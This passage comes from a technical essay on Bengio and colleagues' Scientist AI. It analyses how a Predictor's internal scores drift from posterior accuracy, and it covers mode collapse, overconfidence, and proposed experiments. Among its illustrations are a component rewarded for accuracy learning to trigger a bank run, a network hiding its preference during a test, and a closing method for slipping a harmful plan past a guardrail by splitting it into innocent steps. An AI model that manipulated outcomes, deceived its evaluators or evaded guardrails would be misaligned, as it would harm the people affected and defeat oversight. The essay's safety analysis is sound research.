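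The bank example shows why the definition of success matters. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.30, and looking up the bank's accounts has a 40 percent chance of raising it to 0.6 and a 60 percent chance of lowering it to 0.1. The lookup would reduce the average log loss from 0.61 to 0.46. Sending the bank's customers an alarming message that set off the bank run would reduce it to 0.20. If developers rewarded a component for accuracy about whatever happened next, it would learn to send the message. Under the rule of Bengio and colleagues, sending the message earns no reward, because success means approaching the posterior for a fixed dataset, and causing a bank run doesn't help with that.

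The rule is less clear about the lookup. The accounts are new evidence, so they change the posterior that the Predictor should report rather than reduce its error in approximating the old one. The rule as written covers a calculation or a search for a proof, but developers would need another way to reward a lookup. They could train the component on questions whose outcomes are already recorded, using stored copies of the sources that were available before those outcomes. Useful lookups would then improve its score, and no message could change the recorded outcome.

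Bengio and colleagues leave the full design of a tool-using system to later work. They also warn that training the Predictor itself on feedback from live interaction would no longer be consequence-invariant.

### Telling habits from forecasts, and reading from acting

Researchers could test whether networks estimate the value of computations by giving a looped network a small box of switches and letting it check them, with a penalty for each check, before it predicts the lamp's state. They would state the penalty in the input and calculate the best policy exactly. A network that had learned fixed responses should do well at familiar penalties and badly at new ones. A network that estimated values should run a check that raises its expected score by 0.13 before the penalty if the penalty is 0.10, and skip it if the penalty is 0.30, even for combinations of check and penalty it had never seen.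 It should also run the first of two checks that are useful only together. Researchers could then look for the estimated value in the network's activations and alter it to see whether the choice changed.

Another experiment could test whether choosing computations extends to choosing actions. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 when a switch is up and 0.5 when it is down, and the two positions are equally likely. The average loss is 0.61 without a call, 0.51 with a call that reads the switch, and 0.33 with a call that sets it to "up". Researchers could train some networks on live outcomes with both calls available, to confirm that networks can learn to set the switch. They would train others on recorded outcomes with only the reading call, and teach half of this second group to answer questions about what setting a switch would do.

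After training, the researchers would offer the record-trained networks the setting call and an equally unfamiliar call that did nothing. If the networks chose both equally rarely, that would support the claim that training on fixed data keeps the choice of computations separate from the choice of actions. If the networks that had learned about the effects of setting switches preferred the setting call, knowing those effects would have been enough to break the separation. Requiring the Predictor to learn the effects of its own answers would then carry a risk that blocking the training signal doesn't remove.

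## Whether the internal score would drift from posterior accuracy

A search over hypotheses keeps the candidates that its internal score ranks highest, so a wrong score can make the answer wrong even if the search runs well. The ideal score would be each hypothesis's posterior probability, but normalizing that probability requires a sum over every hypothesis, and a network that could compute the sum would not need to search. For the box with sixty switches, multiplying the prior by the likelihood is enough to rank complete settings correctly, but not to determine whether the candidates found so far hold 95 percent of the posterior or 5 percent.

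Explanations in natural language are harder to score. "A pump failed" doesn't specify which pump failed or when, so its likelihood is an average over the details it omits. Scoring it exactly could require another intractable inference, so the network would have to rank such explanations by a score that takes less computation.

The internal score could measure fit to the data instead of posterior accuracy. In the earlier example with settings A and B, a search that scored by fit and left out the prior gave 0.50 instead of 0.74. A simplicity score has the opposite fault, since it resembles the prior but leaves out the evidence. The score could also favor hypotheses whose consequences the network can work out in its remaining layers, or ones that agree with its first guess. Favoring agreement with the first guess can count the same evidence twice. If two explanations start out equally likely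 and a quick first pass gives one of them 0.7, multiplying that guess by the likelihood again turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84.

Training would correct for some of this drift. The log loss rewards later layers that compensate for the internal score's usual errors, so a network could rank candidates badly and still answer questions like those it was trained on well.

### Many versions against one

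A search can go wrong even when its scores are exact. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 0.6, split evenly among six versions, and theory B has 0.4 and only one version. A search for the most probable version returns B, although theory A is more probable overall.

If A gives some plan a 0.9 chance of causing harm and B gives it 0.1, the exact chance of harm is 0.58. The estimate depends on how many hypotheses the search keeps:

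| Hypotheses kept | A's share of the weight | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Estimates of harm may be especially prone to this error. A plan can often go wrong in many ways, each improbable, while "nothing goes wrong" is a single account. A search that ranked detailed accounts would then favour the harmless one. Scoring A as a whole would avoid the problem, but it requires averaging over the details, the step that made scoring hard to begin with.

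### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search compares 100 equally good candidates, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 too high, or about 3.9 with 10,000 candidates. If the score is the natural logarithm of a candidate's weight, the winner of the smaller search will look about 12 times as probable as it is, and the winner of the larger one nearly 50 times.

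Searching more widely can also make a better candidate harder to pick out. A candidate that is better than all the others by two standard deviations of the scoring error gets the highest score about a third of the time among 100 candidates, but only about 4 percent of the time among 10,000. If the errors are twice as large for half of the 100, the winner nearly always comes from that half, so the search favours the hypotheses that the network scores least accurately.

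A network can learn to discount high scores, and the log loss would reward it for doing so. But the discount would match the size of the errors in training, so it would be too small on unfamiliar questions, where the errors are probably larger.

### Losing half of the posterior

Some training objectives lead an approximation to leave out whole regions of the posterior. Developers often fit an approximate posterior q to the exact posterior p by minimizing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

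KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h)],

where the sum is over all hypotheses. This is practical because it needs only samples from q and the product of prior and likelihood. But every term is multiplied by q(h). As *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) explains, the loss therefore fails to penalize errors where q is small. The result is mode collapse, which *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) defines as covering only some of the target's modes, its separate regions of high probability.

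The earlier example with two switches shows how this happens. The output format gave each switch its own probability, and the closest fit was 0.5 for each. Suppose the data make the switches more strongly correlated, so that the exact posterior is 0.495 for both up, 0.495 for both down and 0.005 for each mismatched setting. The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), swaps the roles of p and q.

| Approximation | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
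|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each switch | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 for each switch | 0.68 | 3.87 |

The reverse divergence is now lowest when the network is nearly certain that both switches are up. An output of 0.01 for each switch would score equally well, so the random starting weights may determine which half of the posterior the network loses. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 0.9 when both switches are up, 0.1 when both are down and 0.5 otherwise. A network that is nearly certain both are up then predicts that the lamp will light with probability 0.89 instead of 0.50. The forward divergence is lowest at 0.5 for each switch, which covers both likely settings but gives half of the probability to mismatched settings that the data almost rule out.

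Prior-fitted networks are trained on simulated outcomes with the log loss, which minimizes a forward divergence, so their training does not reward dropping regions in this way. The danger is greater for a component that learns from a score, such as one that proposes theories.

Dropping regions of the posterior sometimes harms predictions less than blurring them together. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compared the forward and reverse objectives in networks that map a dataset to a posterior over a model's parameters. With a transformer and a flexible output format, the prediction error on one nonlinear regression problem was 0.39 for the reverse objective and 16.1 for the forward one. This is probably because many parameter settings make the same predictions, so losing some of them does little harm, while a blurred mixture of them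 fits badly. Losing a region is dangerous when its predictions differ from the rest, for example when it contains the only explanation under which a plan is harmful.

### Theories that take too much computation

The 2025 design for the Scientist AI also has a biased score, which tends to underrate theories that take a lot of computation to use. Bengio and colleagues explain that these theories are often very detailed and give high probability to only a few configurations of the observations. A network with limited computation tends to miss those configurations, so it underestimates the likelihood.

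Methods that score theories by a variational bound have the same bias. The bound, L in the discussion of the amortization gap, is the log-likelihood minus the inference error, which is larger for theories that are hard to work with. Suppose the log-likelihood of the data is −100 under a physical theory and −105 under a chemical approximation, and the inference errors are 12 and 2. The scores are then −112 and −107, which favour the chemical approximation by 148 to 1, although the likelihoods favour the physical theory by the same ratio.

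*Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020) describes this tendency to favour models for which the bound is tighter. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) gives a small measured example in which the method had to recover a prior standard deviation of 0.155. The method recovered this value when its output format could represent the exact posterior, but returned 0.092 when the format ignored the links between variables.

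More data can correct the ranking if the inference error stays bounded. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that the difference between the bound and a standard selection criterion stays below a constant, so the evidence eventually outweighs that difference. *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection* (2018) proves that selection by the bound is consistent when one of the candidates is true. But an inference network's error could grow with the data. If each observation favoured the physical theory by 0.02 but added 0.05 to that theory's inference error, more data would make the ranking worse.

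Bengio and colleagues accept the bias because a theory is of little use if nobody can compute its predictions. They extend their example of chemists' approximations to biology, which uses still more abstract theories for larger systems, and conclude that the choice of theory should depend on the context. They also see a safety benefit, because theories that contain a hidden agent face what they call a double penalty. Such a theory needs a longer description, and just ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered. Working out the agent's plans would also use computation that the network needs for other predictions.

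The same bias could make a network underestimate the risk of harm through a complicated mechanism. For example, a new industrial process might have a 0.001 chance of causing harm under a simple theory, but a 0.5 chance under a complicated theory in which several by-products react over months. If the data favour the complicated theory by 4 to 1, the exact chance of harm is 0.40. A network that underestimated the complicated theory's log-likelihood by 7 would put the chance at about 0.003, and a guardrail that blocked only risks above 0.01 would allow the process. Likewise, if a schemer had produced some of the data, the double penalty would lower the probability the network gave to the true explanation.

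The error could also compound, because the inference network trains on artificial data from the theories it helps to rate. A theory rated too low would supply fewer examples, so the network would get less practice at working out that theory's consequences. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes a similar loop in methods that choose new simulations according to their current posterior. If such a method wrongly assigns a low probability to a region, it runs few further simulations there and can become more overconfident in every round. Developers could weaken the loop by drawing a fixed share of the simulations from the prior.

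### Missed modes in recent samplers

Bengio and colleagues compare searching for good theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. An altimeter measures the height of one spot at a time, so the map could always be missing a mountain that nobody has visited. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates. This guards against overlooking a known theory, but the system could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

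They also propose training with GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce each hypothesis with a probability proportional to its score. A GFlowNet with zero training loss would sample from the exact posterior. In practice, these networks often get trapped in the modes they find first, according to *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025). The researchers added a second network that explores where the first has a high loss. On one difficult sequence task, this method found over 40 times more distinct valid modes than the comparison methods, so standard training had missed most of the valid modes.

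A forward divergence doesn't guarantee full coverage either, if the training samples come from an imperfect substitute for the posterior. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports two tests in which three objectives, including the forward divergence, each missed modes. A mode that is absent from the samples contributes nothing to training. According to the paper, samples can also have even weights, normally a good sign, when the sampler has missed other modes. This limits another of Bengio and colleagues' safeguards, which is to put confidence intervals around the Predictor's estimates and use stricter thresholds when the intervals are wide. An interval calculated from the hypotheses already found could be narrow and still exclude the true value.

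Longer training may not recover a lost mode. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) reports that a simple linear model learned different numbers of modes from different random starting weights. The model could represent more modes than it learned, so the paper attributes the collapse to how training proceeds. Some of the poor solutions were stable, so more training of the same kind would not have moved the model away from them.

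### Overconfidence and unfamiliar data

Researchers usually check a posterior estimator by drawing true values from the prior, simulating data and counting how often the estimator's intervals contain the truth. An overconfident estimator has intervals that are too narrow. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes neural estimators trained on simulations as generally prone to this, but the measured results vary:

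- In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), 200 tests on a model of a damped oscillator showed mild overconfidence.
- *OneFlowSBI* (2026) found good calibration on most tasks and clear overconfidence on one, where the model also had to generate 92 coordinates of noise.
- In *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025), the estimates were mostly well calibrated and slightly underconfident about one parameter.
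- TabPFN had the best average rank on two calibration measures in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), which applied it to numerical summaries of data such as images and text.

Amortized inference isn't always overconfident. More simulations often help, but *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* found that even a large number doesn't guarantee wide enough intervals.

Good calibration is also weak evidence that a network has found the posterior. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that an estimator that always returns the prior passes this kind of test. In the three-coin example, a network that ignored every toss and gave each coin a probability of one third would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The test can also overlook a small region missing from the network's posterior. If the true value lies there 1 percent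 of the time, 200 test cases would include only about two from that region.

Unfamiliar data cause a different kind of failure. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), when real data differ from the simulations used to train an amortized estimator, its answers can drift from the correct posterior for the assumed model and reflect the training distribution and the network's own tendencies. A conventional sampler that has run long enough returns that posterior even if the model describes the world badly. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) adds that, with a wrong model, such a sampler converges on the closest available parameters, and that neural estimators have no such guarantee yet. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) notes that an amortized estimator can miss the posterior even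 when the model is correct, because training uses a limited number of simulations.

In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, methods that learned from 1,000 calibration examples as well as simulations came close to good calibration on a simple Gaussian problem, while estimators trained only on simulations did not. Prior-fitted networks have the same weakness. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), their calibration holds only for tasks that their training prior adequately captures.

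These studies measured outputs and didn't look for an internal search. They show that trained approximations depart from the posterior in ways that a biased internal score would cause, but the output format or a shortage of training data can cause the same errors.

### When a biased score becomes an objective

Some errors in a score would only mean that training was unfinished. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), an estimator was overconfident about one parameter, and its calibration improved when the researchers raised the number of simulations from 3,000 to 30,000. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty computational, because more computation can reduce it without new real data. Researchers could check for it with the box of thirty interacting switches, where they can calculate exact posteriors, by training several copies of the network from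 different starting weights and tracking their errors. Errors that shrank in every copy would be due to unfinished training, while errors that stopped shrinking and differed between copies would suggest that the copies had settled into missing some modes of the posterior.

Other errors would appear only on unfamiliar questions. If simple explanations were nearly always correct in training, a network could score explanations by simplicity and lose almost no accuracy. Researchers could train networks on boxes where the correct setting was nearly always simple, then test them on boxes where it was complicated. If the networks gave complicated settings too little probability, and raising those settings' internal scores corrected the answers, the score would be the cause of the error. Such a score is a proxy in the sense of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It could also be the kind of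 shared flaw that lowers many harm estimates at once, but it would still only make the network's answers wrong.

A score is an objective in the dangerous sense when the network also chooses its answers by how they will affect the score. A score that favours whatever is easy to compute would bias the network toward simple explanations, but if the network chose answers to improve that score, it would give ones that made later events easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar danger, that a system which maximized its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

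For the bias to lead to the objective, a network would have to represent the effects of its own answers, apply the score to those effects and use the result to change its answer. Training on fixed data doesn't reward any of these steps, although the Predictor must learn to forecast the effects of its answers for other reasons. The Sokoban agents acted on plans they had rated internally, but they had learned from rewards for their actions. None of the studies of posterior estimators tested for such behaviour, so the lack of reports is weak evidence against it.

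Researchers could test a network with questions about the past, which its answers cannot change. They would ask whether a certain switch had been up, and tell the network that the next box would be easy if it answered above 0.5 and hard if it answered below 0.5. In half of the trials they would reverse the rule. If the exact posterior were 0.45, a network with a biased score might answer 0.48 under both rules. A network that acted on a preference for easy boxes would answer above 0.5 under the original rule and below 0.5 under the reversed one. If it did, the researchers could alter the internal score to favour hard boxes and see whether the pattern reversed. A deceptive network might recognize the test and hide its preference, so equal answers would be less conclusive than unequal ones.

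Someone could also exploit a biased score, even if the network had no goal of its own. If they knew that the network underrated complicated explanations, they could get a harmful plan past the guardrail by dividing it into steps that each had a simple, innocent explanation. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it excludes adversarial queries. Developers would have to find such weaknesses by paying people to exploit them, since people looking for the score's worst errors will find cases too rare to affect its average accuracy.
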